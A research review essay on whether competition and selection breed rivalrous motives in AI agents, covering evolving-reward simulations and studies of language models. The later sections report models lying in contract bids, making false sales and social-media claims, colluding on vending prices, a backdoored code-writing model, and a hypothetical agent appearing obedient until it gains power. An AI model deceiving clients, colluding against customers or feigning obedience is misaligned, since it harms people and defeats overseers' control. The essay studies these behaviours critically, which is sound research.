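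This experiment is the best suited to finding a wish to outdo others, but it reports evolved weights only for the shared networks. Selection on the group's total works against harming a member, since each tag lowers that total by 51. Envy might instead have evolved in the networks that agents owned individually under random matching, but the researchers remark only that these tended to evolve selfishly. They did find more tagging in Harvest with individual networks than with the best shared ones. An agent loses a point by tagging and gains no apple directly, so it may tag because it dislikes others' gains or to drive greedy pickers away.

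Selection may have favored tagging only weakly. By the harm condition, losing 1 point to make one rival lose 50 raises relative fitness in a population of 50 only because the other 49 agents lose an average of 50/49 points, slightly more than the tagger's 1. A few missed shots would reverse that. A smaller population or a smaller point loss for the tagger would have made a stronger test.

The experiment was also limited because agents saw one another's rewards exactly, which real agents rarely can. In a variant that used players' expected future rewards, results were generally worse and less stable. The error bars show differences between agents in a population, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the whole experiment were repeated.

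### Selection without a score

In the experiments above, the researchers chose a score and copied the agents that did best on it. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, instead used no score. Their agents were circles on a flat surface that gained energy by eating and lost it by living and moving. Old or low-energy agents were more likely to die, and high-energy agents were more likely to have a child. Each child received 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of the parent's reward function.

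Only two reward weights could evolve, one for each item of food eaten and one for the effort of moving. Kanagawa and Doya expected food to become rewarding and movement to become unpleasant, like fatigue. From random starting values, the food weight did become positive. The movement weight evolved to either a large positive value or a slightly negative one. The large positive value surprised them, because an agent that enjoys moving may waste energy. The movement weight was smaller when food was sparser or periodically moved.

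Selection kept a reward weight stable only when it mattered for survival. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving, presumably because agents with poor reward functions also had enough to eat. When the researchers added food with a fifth of the usual energy, or poison that took energy away, the weights for these items were unstable, while the weight for normal food stayed steady.

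The agents always competed for food, since what one ate was gone for the others. But neither weight referred to other agents, so competition could only change how much each agent liked food and movement.

### Fear of predators and attraction to them

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added a second species and two more weights. Prey ate food items that reappeared at random places, and predators ate prey. The predator and prey robots of the 1990s had inherited the networks that controlled them. Here, a newborn inherited only its reward weights and had to learn everything else from a randomly initialised network. At each step, its reward was

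$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\frac{|f|}{F} + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}},$$

where $n$ is the number of items it ate and $|f|/F$ is its effort as a share of the maximum. The sensor readings $s$ measure how close the nearest prey and the nearest predator are, from 0 when none is in range to 1 on contact. Fear is a negative $w_{\text{pred}}$. A prey with a weight of −20 loses 1 point of reward at every step on which its predator reading is 0.5.

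Each run lasted 10.24 million steps and began with 150 prey, 10 predators and weights close to zero. The populations could grow to 450 prey and 50 predators. The researchers ran each setting with five random seeds. In the default setting, a run produced about 500 generations of prey but about 50 of predators, because predators needed roughly ten times as much energy to reproduce. Prey numbers fell as predators multiplied, then recovered as predators declined, in cycles of about a million steps.

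In three of the five runs, most prey evolved a fear of predators. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive $w_{\text{pred}}$, which made being near predators rewarding. Prey evolved a liking for other prey in most runs, and a strong one in these two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that prey in groups had less need to avoid predators individually. In the same two runs, predators evolved almost no reward for being near prey, perhaps because the prey came to them. In nearly all runs, predators evolved a liking for other predators, which may have led them to places with more prey.

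Both kinds of prey coexisted in one run after the population split into two lineages about 5 million steps in. One lineage was mostly attracted to predators, liked other prey, and lived in larger groups. The other feared predators, disliked other prey, was more often alone, and turned away more sharply when a predator was close. The fearful lineage became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps.

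The other four runs also contained some prey with positive $w_{\text{pred}}$ and some with negative. Kanagawa and Doya suggest, but didn't test, that a strategy unlike the majority's can do well, which would be negative frequency dependence. One could test this by starting the two lineages at different proportions and checking whether the rarer one always gains.

### More dangerous predators and scarcer food

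The researchers also varied how wide an area the predators could bite and how fast the food came back. The table gives average populations and the main differences in the prey's rewards.

| Setting | Prey | Predators | Prey's rewards compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mouths | 398 | 23.5 | Weaker fear and less liking for other prey |
| Default | 349 | 23.1 | |
| Large mouths | 331 | 22.2 | Stronger fear, more liking for other prey, less reward for food |
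| Less food | 375 | 18.5 | More dislike of other prey, fear about the same |
| More food | 342 | 25.4 | Less fear, with most prey attracted to predators |

Prey therefore liked company more when predators hunted better and less when food was scarce. A group offers some protection against better hunters. When food was scarce, neighbours competed for it, and there were also fewer predators to hide from. Extra food raised the number of predators and slightly lowered the number of prey.

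In another experiment, the researchers replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any agent that hit them. In all five reported runs, the agents evolved to like being near the pitfalls and to dislike one another. Food had piled up around the pitfalls, so agents that went there ate more, and some survived three or four collisions.

The pitfalls are a fixed test, like the maze, while predators adapt to their prey. But predators also move, kill outright and multiply when prey are plentiful, and the pitfalls did none of these things, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show that fear needs an adapting enemy. Kanagawa and Doya think all of these differences may matter. An experiment with predators that hunt but don't evolve would show how much the adaptation contributes.

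### Predators that disliked eating

Predators with small mouths evolved a large reward for eating, which makes sense because they seldom catch anything. In predators with large mouths, the average reward for eating became negative. Only one of the five large-mouth runs reported had predators with positive weights for both eating and being near prey, and the predator population in that run grew markedly.

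In a sixth run with large mouths, the predators went extinct after about 2 million steps. Shortly before that, their rewards for eating and for being near prey had both been high, and the number of prey had suddenly dropped. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of eating kept the other populations from destroying their own food supply.

That explanation is incomplete, because a predator that holds back leaves more prey for its rivals, which then have more young. Restraint can still spread if the spared prey mostly feed the predator's relatives, or if whole populations of greedy predators die out. The researchers in effect imposed the second condition by leaving the extinct run out of the results. Predators with very large mouths might also catch plenty of prey by accident, in which case the reward for eating would hardly affect their survival and could drift. Drift would explain values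 on both sides of zero better than it explains a negative average.

Leaving out runs that ended in extinction also affects other results. The researchers used five of 13 runs with extra food, five of six with less food, and five of seven with pitfalls. The finding that prey like predators when they have extra food therefore describes the minority of those runs that avoided extinction.

None of the four weights could represent a desire to outdo others. The closest is $w_{\text{prey}}$, which made hungry prey avoid one another, but the reward it gives depends only on distance. A neighbour that has just eaten gives the same reward as one about to starve at the same distance, so prey might keep away from their rivals but could not like seeing them fail. The study is good evidence that selection can make a motive about other agents positive or negative depending on circumstances. It gives no evidence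 about whether selection would produce envy, because envy could not have evolved in it.

### Rewards that mothers revise

In the experiments described so far, reward functions changed by random mutation. In Richard Bailey's *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2025), mothers change them based on their own experience. His simulated creatures, called Ents, eat plants, grow, mate and die in a three-dimensional world. Their reward has seven components: eating, having offspring, pain, and each of four "currencies" that they can collect or exchange. The weight for pain is fixed as a reference for the other six, which can change.

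Each Ent inherits its mother's weights, along with a record of how much reward to expect from each component by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, the program compares the reward she has collected with this record. If she has collected more than expected from a component, her child gets a higher weight and a higher expectation for it, and if she has collected less, both go down.

This rule could create a feedback loop. An Ent that happens to find many coins has a child with a larger reward for coins, and the reward could keep growing over generations, much as a preference and a trait grow together in runaway selection. This growth can stop because Ents that spend their time on coins have fewer offspring.

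Bailey tested this with coins that took time and energy to collect and gave no benefit. He started the Ents with a reward of 0.3 for each coin, the same as the reward for eating. A steady supply of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds did no harm, but at 50 or more, every population died out. He then raised the supply gradually from 10 to beyond the fatal level. With fixed rewards, all 80 populations collapsed, although those that kept learning lasted about 50% longer than those that didn't. With rewards that mothers could revise, 80% of populations survived a slow increase and 83% a faster one. The reward for coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04, while the rewards for eating and offspring hardly changed.

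In another test, the coins acted as vitamins, which gave energy and made reproduction more likely. The reward for coins rose to the maximum of 1, and the reward for eating fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones. When coins were a weak poison, the reward for them fell to 0.01 and 75% of populations survived. A stronger poison killed all 12 populations. Ents that had never met coins learned to ignore useless ones, but came to value vitamins over about 15,000 seconds.

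Revising the rewards didn't always help. When Bailey also let the Ents' physical traits evolve, 75% of populations survived the slow increase in coins, but none of 12 survived the fast increase.

The results show that inherited rewards can follow a changing environment within a few thousand seconds, but they are weak evidence about which motives ordinary selection would produce. Bailey built the direction of change into the rule, whereas mutation has no direction. All the Ents also act through one shared neural network, trained on everyone's experience. An Ent's reward weights therefore influence its behaviour only through their small share in the common training, so selection can hardly favour a motive for its effect on the behaviour of the Ent that carries it.

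The reward weights also could not encode rivalry, because an Ent's reward depended only on the food it ate, the offspring it bore, the harm it suffered and what it owned. An Ent that bit another was rewarded for the meal but not for the victim's loss.

### A target that moves

Bailey's coins changed because he changed them. In a coevolving population, the other agents do the changing, which is why Abrantes and colleagues see no clear fixed point for evolving rewards. They define the best reward function for an agent as

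$$\mathcal R^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal R}\ \mathbb E\big[F(h_{\mathcal R}, E)\big],$$

where $h_{\mathcal R}$ is the series of policies that the agent learns when it pursues the reward $\mathcal R$, $E$ is its environment, including the other agents' policies, and $F$ is its fitness. This gives a definite answer only if $E$ is fixed, which means that no other agent is learning.

The target need not move forever, though. In the hawk–dove game, a reward for fighting would raise an agent's fitness while hawks were rare and lower it once they were common. At the balance point, agents that liked fighting and agents that disliked it would be equally fit. Evolving rewards therefore have no target fixed in advance, and whether they settle depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, they might keep circling. The changes in the capture-the-flag weights fit a moving target, but they also fit a single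 improving agent that needs different incentives as it learns, so they don't show which explanation is right.

Abrantes and colleagues avoid the problem with a reward function that never needs to change. At each step, an agent receives

$$r_i = \sum_{j\ \text{alive}} k(g_i, g_j),$$

where $k$ is the fraction of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ share. An agent counts itself, and at its death it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes that will be alive afterwards, with later ones counting for less. This reward is high when the agent's genes survive and multiply, whatever the other agents do. Abrantes and colleagues say it is always aligned with fitness, though it may not be the best reward for learning.

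One experiment placed five founding agents, each with a different genome, in a grid world. Agents gathered food, reproduced when they had stored enough, and could attack their neighbours. Killing another agent gave the attacker half of the victim's food. At first the agents learned to attack everybody they met. As they got better at gathering food and their families grew, they killed more of their own relatives. Each agent could see its degree of kinship with those nearby, and the agents then learned to use this to attack more selectively. Finally, agents past reproductive age let younger relatives kill them, which passed half their food on to the family.

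The reward function did not reward agents for outdoing others. Since $k$ is never negative, a stranger's death added nothing to an agent's reward. The reward also did not depend on a family's share of the population, so ten identical relatives added as much reward among 20 agents as among 100. The agents attacked strangers because food was limited and strangers carried some.

An observer who saw only the attacks could not have distinguished these agents from agents with a negative $\lambda$. Adding food would help, because agents that attack to feed their families would have much less reason to attack once everyone had plenty, while agents that dislike others' success would have as much reason as before.

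## Language models selected or tuned by competition

Wang and colleagues could inspect the weights that their apple pickers put on other players' gains. Language models have no such short list of weights, so researchers mostly have to infer a model's motives from its behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. Suppose a company tunes a model to write sales pitches that beat a competitor's, and the model starts inventing product features. It may have learned a *tactic*, adding specific details because they help pitches sell. Its *disposition* may have changed, so that it makes more false statements in any task, such as summarising a medical report. Or it may have acquired the *goal* of beating rivals, which it would also pursue by other means.

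### Tuning on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for an electronics product from its description, and twenty simulated customers read both and chose one. GPT-4o-mini played the customers, using short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the other two tasks, the model wrote campaign statements for voters or posts about news articles for social media users. In every task, the model was instructed to stay faithful to the source.

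El and Zou compared two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* discards the pitch that fewer customers chose and trains the model to make the other one more probable, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. *Text feedback* does the same, and also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches. If several customers mention battery life, for example, the model can learn which part of the pitch persuaded them. For one product, the quantities that training minimises are

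$$L_{\text{rejection}} = -\ln \pi(m^* \mid a), \qquad L_{\text{feedback}} = L_{\text{rejection}} - \sum_{i=1}^{20} \ln \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a text, $a$ is the product description, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two pitches, $m^*$ is the winner, and $t_i$ is what customer $i$ thought.

The sales training selects among texts, as happens when a model trains on its own judgements, but its audience never changes. The same model writes both pitches without knowing how a competitor is doing. The training therefore rewards pleasing customers and gives the model no opportunity to harm a rival.

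### More approval and more false claims

After tuning, each model competed against its untuned version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content, such as numbers in a post that were missing from the article. The table shows the gains and harms that El and Zou report in their abstract. A gain of 6.3 points means the tuned model won 56.3% of contests. The last column gives the share of texts with each harm before and after tuning.

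| Task | Gain in points | Tuned model behind the gain | Relative rise in harm | Tuned model behind the harm | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Deceptive marketing, 14.0% | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9 | Llama, text feedback | Disinformation, 22.3% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| Elections | 4.9 | Llama, text feedback | Populist language, 12.5% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% to 30.01% |
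| Social media | 7.5 | Qwen, text feedback | Disinformation, 188.6% | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media | 7.5 | Qwen, text feedback | Encouraging unsafe acts, 16.3% | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% to 1.86% |

For sales and elections, the abstract reports a gain from one tuned model alongside a harm from a different one. In sales, the Llama model that gained 6.3 points made only 5.7% more deceptive claims.

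The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three or four pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times and flagged 18, 26 and 26 from the untuned model and 28, 26 and 26 from the tuned one. The whole difference comes from one check. The rise in social media disinformation is much larger and appears in every check. But the test counts any new number as disinformation, and one of El and Zou's examples is a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78.

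The harms also were not closely related to success. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's sales by only 0.08 points, yet its deceptive marketing rose by 57%. Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell by 15% or 29%, depending on the method. A useful control would be to tune a model on pitches picked at random. If its false claims also increased, the cause would be the tuning itself and not the audience's choices.

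El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. With this second audience, 13 of the 20 measured harms increased, compared with 18 with the first. Deceptive marketing and populist language rose for both models, both methods and both audiences, so these are the best-supported results. With the second audience, election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly, although most of the gains in approval were larger than with the first.

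Real people also preferred the pitches from Llama tuned with text feedback, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou note that real audiences might also punish invented facts, because they have outside knowledge that the simulated customers lacked.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training only for persuasion can produce misbehaviour even without instructions to misbehave, and that safeguards can reduce it. If so, competition may matter less in El and Zou's tasks than the audience's inability to check claims. A customer who cannot tell whether a phone case is silicone may reward a false claim that it is, even when only one company sells phone cases.

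### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents revised their own instructions while the models' weights stayed fixed. Two agents bid for a contract from a client who saw only what they said. In one of the 50 scenarios, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both requirements, so an honest bidder admits to a flaw.

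The researchers tested six models. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, which compared each bidder's statements with that bidder's private profile. After a five-round session, one bidder reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its instructions, while the other did not adapt. The table shows the results when the instructions allowed deception.

| Model | Win rate before and after | Sessions with a lie | Lies per session |
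|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 12% to 56% | 94% to 98% | 3.88 to 3.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% to 24% | 92% to 94% | 3.17 to 3.74 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% to 30% | 94% to 96% | 3.88 to 3.92 |
| GPT-5 | 8% to 46% | 98% to 96% | 3.58 to 3.84 |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 42% | 90% to 90% | 3.42 to 3.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 6% to 46% | 94% to 98% | 3.40 to 3.72 |

All six models lied in at least 90% of sessions before they adapted. The models lied in 84% to 94% of sessions even when the instructions did not mention deception. Adaptation therefore can't have caused the lying, and it increased the amount only slightly. Qwen won more than four times as often after adapting but told slightly fewer lies per session. Ying and colleagues think the agents learned to lie more effectively, which a count of lies would not show. The agents may also have learned to write better proposals, for example by addressing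 each of the client's requirements.

The win rates before adaptation are also hard to interpret. The client is instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, so their win rates should add up to 100%. They do when the bidders debate over several turns, but the figures before adaptation come from single-turn bidding, where the two rates add up to 16% at most. Ying and colleagues do not explain who won the rest. If Qwen's true starting rate against a similar opponent was about 50%, a final rate of 56% would be a small improvement.

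Using GPT-4o in both roles is less of a problem for detecting lies than for measuring success. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and largely agreed with its judgements. But an agent that adapts to feedback from one client may learn what persuades GPT-4o and do worse with a different client.

In a smaller experiment with three of the models and ten scenarios, the researchers told some agents that ethics were secondary to winning, and told others not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini won every contract under the honesty instruction. But under that instruction the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 when they reflected without guidance, even though they lied in fewer turns. Their results therefore do not show how an honest bidder would do.

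Ying and colleagues also tested strategies from one scenario in nine others. Before adaptation, agents won 11% to 22% of contracts. With strategies developed under the deception instruction, Gemini and Qwen won every contract. Qwen won 67% with a strategy developed under the honesty instruction. The researchers conclude that deception transfers better to new tasks. In all nine scenarios, however, agents still bid against a rival for a client who could not check the facts, so the result does not show whether they would lie in other kinds of task.

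### Whether lying is evolutionarily stable

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. By Maynard Smith's definition, that means a few honest mutants could not spread in a population of liars. They did not test this, because they ran one round of adaptation in which one agent edited its own instructions and no agents reproduced.

The test itself would be simple. Let $w$ be the chance that a lying bidder beats an honest one, and let $p$ be the share of liars in the population. Two bidders of the same kind each win half the time, so the average win rates are

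$$f_{\text{liar}} = \tfrac12 p + w(1-p), \qquad f_{\text{honest}} = (1-w)p + \tfrac12(1-p).$$

For any share $p$ of liars in the population, the expected win rate of liars minus that of honest bidders is $w - \tfrac12$, where $w$ is the probability that a liar beats an honest bidder. If $w$ is above one half, lying spreads from a few agents to all of them, and a few honest bidders cannot then spread again. If $w$ is below one half, honest bidding takes over. Researchers would need to measure $w$ to know which case applies, but the experiment had hardly any honest bidders.

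The answer also depends on how often the client detects lies. If the client detects a lie with probability $q$ and then hires the honest bidder, a liar's chance of winning falls from $w$ to $(1-q)w$. If $w$ is 80%, lying is no longer an advantage once the client detects more than 37.5% of lies. The client in the experiment never saw the bidders' private profiles, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture the long-term effects of reputation.

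### A simulated year of vending machines

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied models not tuned for competition. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation maintained by Andon Labs, about four agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a year. Each agent starts with $500, buys its own stock, sets its own prices and is scored on its own profit. The agents share customers, can email one another, and can transfer money or goods. They are instructed to run a profitable business, and the instructions don't mention deception or collusion.

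The researchers analysed 2,583 emails from 20 such simulations with 13 models. A language model classified each email, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They counted 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Every simulation had at least one such email. Judges from two other model families gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%, but only 7.4% of the emails were classified as misaligned by all three judges.

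About 65% of the flagged emails contained false claims, often about past payments or deliveries. The agents could have looked up every payment they misreported, and in 73% of those cases they had viewed their payment records within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues also had a model read summaries of the agents' reasoning. It found explicit intent in 33 of 218 flagged emails, but in none of the 131 with false claims. The summaries may leave out some intent, but many of the false claims could be mistakes. If emails with false claims are excluded, 4.4% of the emails remain flagged.

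To see how competition affected performance, Li and colleagues also had 12 of the models run their businesses alone in a version of the simulation. The models earned $3,076 on average alone and $1,447 among competitors, and nine of the 12 earned less when competing. The comparison covers profit and survival, not misconduct, because an agent on its own has no competitors to email, so it cannot show that competition made the models less honest. The lower profit also doesn't show that the models were harming each other, because competing agents had to share customers.

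More capable models did not misbehave more often. Li and colleagues ranked the 12 models by the profit each made running the business alone and found a correlation of −0.07 with the share of misaligned emails. They also found no sign that stronger models targeted weaker ones. With 12 models, though, a correlation would have to be about ±0.6 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The comparison also left out Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest rate of misaligned emails (38.1%), because it had not run the business alone.

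If a competitor had recently sent an agent a misaligned email, the odds that the agent's next email to that competitor would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high. This would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. The link held when Li and colleagues compared each agent with itself, so it is not only due to some agents being less honest than others. They do not claim that one misaligned email caused the next, but if it did, an agent's honesty would depend partly on how honest its competitors were. Misaligned emails became less common over the year.

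### Competitors that cooperate or collude

About a fifth of the misaligned emails in the vending simulation involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water, and said that two other operators were already discussing prices. Li and colleagues count this as misconduct because price-fixing harms customers, but it is also an attempt to cooperate with rivals.

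In the two-firm market from earlier, if both firms cut output from 4 to 3, each earns 18 instead of 16. A firm that cares about its own profit gains 2, while a firm that cares only about its lead over the other gains nothing. A proposal to fix prices therefore fits a goal of making money better than a goal of beating rivals. The proposal could also be a trick, because if one firm cuts its output to 3 and the other then raises its output to 4.5, the first earns 13.5 and the second 20.25.

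Judging whether such proposals are sincere requires knowing whether the agents kept to the agreed prices. Li and colleagues instead checked whether agents kept promises to transfer money or goods. Agents kept 57% of the promises made in misaligned emails and 32% of those made in neutral emails. The 57% figure is based on only 58 promises, but it suggests that at least some misaligned emails were part of deals the agents meant to honour.

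Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sara Fish and colleagues in which competing language models that set prices and could see each other's prices colluded without an explicit agreement. Jussi Keppo and colleagues found in 2026 that such collusion weakens when the agents differ, as they would in most real markets.

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) surveys other experiments on language-model agents. In one, competing agents began to cooperate without being told to. In another, agents that at first treated their interactions as zero-sum gradually formed a social contract. A competitive setting is therefore not enough to make models try to outdo one another, at least when cooperation benefits them. These experiments did not select agents for ranking above their rivals, and such selection would reduce the benefit of cooperating.

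### Tests that would separate the explanations

The three explanations for a tuned model's false sales claims predict different behaviour when the situation changes. The table gives simplified predictions of how the tuned model would behave compared with an untuned copy.

| Situation | Learned tactic for sales pitches | Less honest disposition | Goal of beating rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a medical report | No change | More false claims | No change |
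| Writing a pitch when there is no competing seller | False claims continue | False claims continue | False claims stop |
| Paying 1 point to cost a rival 6 | Declines | Declines | Accepts |

Narrow training can change a model's broader disposition. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow sets of unsafe data and found that the models also became harmful or deceptive in unrelated tasks. El and Zou's training data were much milder, since GPT-4o flagged fewer than 3% of the sales pitches. El and Zou checked only text from the task each model was tuned on, so their results cannot show whether a model learned a tactic for that task or a broader disposition.

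In Ying and colleagues' experiment, adaptation could change only the written instructions. Restoring the original instructions undoes the adaptation, so what an agent learned is best described as a tactic. The high rate of lying before adaptation could reflect an existing disposition in the models or their reading of what a bidder is supposed to do. Running the same models in a task with no contract to win would help distinguish these explanations.

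The choice in the table's last row can also measure how strongly a model wants to beat a rival. Suppose one option gives the model 6 points and its rival 8, and the other gives the model 5 and its rival 2. With the reward function $r = x + \lambda\bar x$ from the evolving-reward experiments, the model prefers the second option if

$$5 + 2\lambda > 6 + 8\lambda, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda < -\tfrac16 .$$

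Varying the amounts would show roughly where the model switches and so give an estimate of $\lambda$. A single result would be weak evidence, since a model may harm its rival only because the task looks like a game it is supposed to win. Researchers would have to describe the choice in several ways, including some that do not mention winning, and ask the untuned model too.

A contest for a single contract is zero-sum, like capture the flag, so it cannot reveal such a preference. The vending simulation is more suitable because an agent can raise its own profit without lowering anyone else's, or give up profit to hurt a competitor. An agent that wanted to beat its rivals might cut prices so far that everyone lost money, like the firm that produced 6 in the two-firm market. Li and colleagues treat price cuts that an agent makes on its own as ordinary competition, so their count of misaligned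 emails excludes them.

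## Whether bred agents would care mainly about beating one another

A vending agent that cuts its prices may want more customers, or it may want its rivals to fail. None of the experiments described so far can show which motive long competition would produce. That would take a population bred by rank for many rounds, reward functions that could become envious, and a record of what those functions turned into. People who expect bred agents to care mainly about beating one another rely on an argument instead:

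1. Selection copies the agents with the highest fitness.
2. When agents compete, their fitness depends mostly on their rivals.
3. Agents come to pursue whatever reliably went with fitness in the past.
4. So bred agents will pursue goals that concern their rivals, above all the goal of beating them.

### How much of an agent comes from selection

In 1970, George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population between one round and the next. Let $z$ be 1 for an agent that wants to beat others and 0 for an agent that only wants points for itself, so the average $\bar z$ is the share of rivalrous agents. Let $w$ be the number of copies an agent leaves, and $\Delta z$ the average difference between an agent's copies and the agent itself. Then

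$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive if rivalrous agents leave more copies. The other term covers mutation and any training the copies receive.

Suppose half the agents are rivalrous and leave 1.1 copies each on average, while the others leave 0.9. Selection alone would raise the rivalrous share from 50% to 55%. But if training turns one in ten of the rivalrous copies into agents that only want points, the share ends up at 49.5%, so a fairly small effect of training cancels a large advantage in selection. Training could also make agents more rivalrous, for example by rewarding them for winning.

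In capture the flag, agents learned from hundreds of thousands of games, but their reward weights could mutate only about 22 times. Most language models don't come from a breeding population. Eric Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that current AI systems got their abilities by being optimised for task performance, not by being selected to survive on their own. He adds that developers adopt one another's ideas through papers and shared code, whereas bats cannot borrow wings from birds. The argument that selection would give agents rivalrous goals is therefore strongest for populations in which someone copies and deletes whole agents many times, and much weaker for a model that a company trains once and then adjusts.

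### Predicting a rival and wanting it to lose

An agent's fitness can depend on its rivals without giving it any reason to care about them. For example, a breeder might give each agent a fixed test separately and select agents by rank.

In a duel, the best move depends on what the opponent will do, so selection favours agents that predict opponents well. Agents with nearly any goal would need this skill in such a game. A poker player, for example, may study the habits of everyone at the table purely to win money. Finding that a bred agent models its opponents in detail would therefore not show that it wants them to lose.

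An agent's desire for its rivals to lose makes a difference only when it can choose between doing well itself and finishing ahead of them. Even then, rivalry should spread more easily in very small groups, according to the harm condition described earlier.

### What agents would learn to want

Richard Ngo (2020), in *Multi-agent safety*, considers agents raised in large simulated worlds where most of the challenges come from other agents. If researchers reward each agent for gathering virtual food, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions to get more of it. The researchers care about these skills and hardly about the food, but food is much easier to reward. Ngo therefore predicts that such agents' most intelligent behaviour will come from their interactions, and that their reward function will not directly call for it.

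The same would apply to motives. An agent might come to want resources for their own sake because having them helped in almost every situation it met. Ngo expects motives that are useful nearly everywhere to become most firmly established. He gives gathering resources and building coalitions as examples, but not beating others. A constant wish to outdo one's partners could even be a handicap in a coalition. If Ngo is right that interaction matters more than reward, the outcome depends on the kind of interaction, and a world where agents can form alliances should produce different motives from a series of duels.

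To favour one motive over another, selection also needs situations in which the two lead to different behaviour. Suppose some agents want points for themselves and others want the biggest possible lead. They act alike except in a fraction $f$ of their games, where the lead-seekers have a fitness advantage of $a$. The ratio of lead-seekers to other agents then grows by a factor of about $e^{fa}$ per round. If $f$ is 1% and $a$ is 10%, lead-seekers take about 4,600 rounds to go from 1% of the population to half of it, and in a population of 50 chance would probably eliminate them first. If $f$ is 50%, they take about 92 rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game $f$ is 0, because more points for one player always mean a bigger lead, so selection on results cannot favour either motive.

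In the most competitive games, such as chess and tag, an agent does well only by beating others, so these games are poor places to breed a distinct desire to beat others. An agent bred in one might want to win, but its history would not determine what it wants when beating others and doing well require different actions.

Ngo also points out that humans do not pursue genetic fitness directly, and suggests the concept was too abstract for their motivational systems to acquire easily. Relative fitness in a bred population is abstract too. It depends on the average score of agents that an individual may never meet, and on a copying rule that it never observes. Points, food, allies and the current opponent are much more concrete. A bred agent would more plausibly come to want to win its current match than to rank high in its population. Language models may be an exception, since their training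 text describes tournaments and rankings and they could represent such a goal from the start.

### Training agents to obey

Ngo worries that agents might keep such motives after training. He compares agents that grow up in simulated worlds to humans, whose basic drives formed over a very long period but who need only a few years of learning to do a modern job. He imagines an agent that came to want resources in its simulated world and then received a little further training to run a company. It might lose the desire to hoard, or it might reason that it will get more in the long run by appearing obedient until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it requires only one further inference, while the first requires removing a goal that training had reinforced for a very long time.

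Experiments on language models give mixed evidence about how firmly trained dispositions hold. Betley and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can make a model harmful in unrelated tasks, which suggests that a little training can change a broad disposition. But in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave a certain year, and this behaviour survived the usual safety training. In both cases, the researchers put in the unwanted behaviour on purpose, so neither experiment shows how firmly a motive would hold after millions of rounds of competition.

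Ngo argues that penalising bad behaviour could be difficult because "bad" may have no clear meaning in a world built only to teach general skills. Taking another agent's virtual food harms nobody. He therefore proposes directly training agents to want to obey humans. Humans would give instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. Many instructions should conflict with what the agents already want, so that only obedience is reliably rewarded. Rivalrous agents, for example, might be told to give the prize to the loser.

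Commenters on the proposal objected that an agent might obey only because it expects to be deleted otherwise, and stop once it leaves the simulation. They also argued that if agents obey voices, other agents can gain by imitating the voice, for example by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The population would then learn to distrust any instruction that departs from the usual format. Another commenter expected agents that already wanted resources to learn that obedience gets them resources, as in Ngo's own example of the company.

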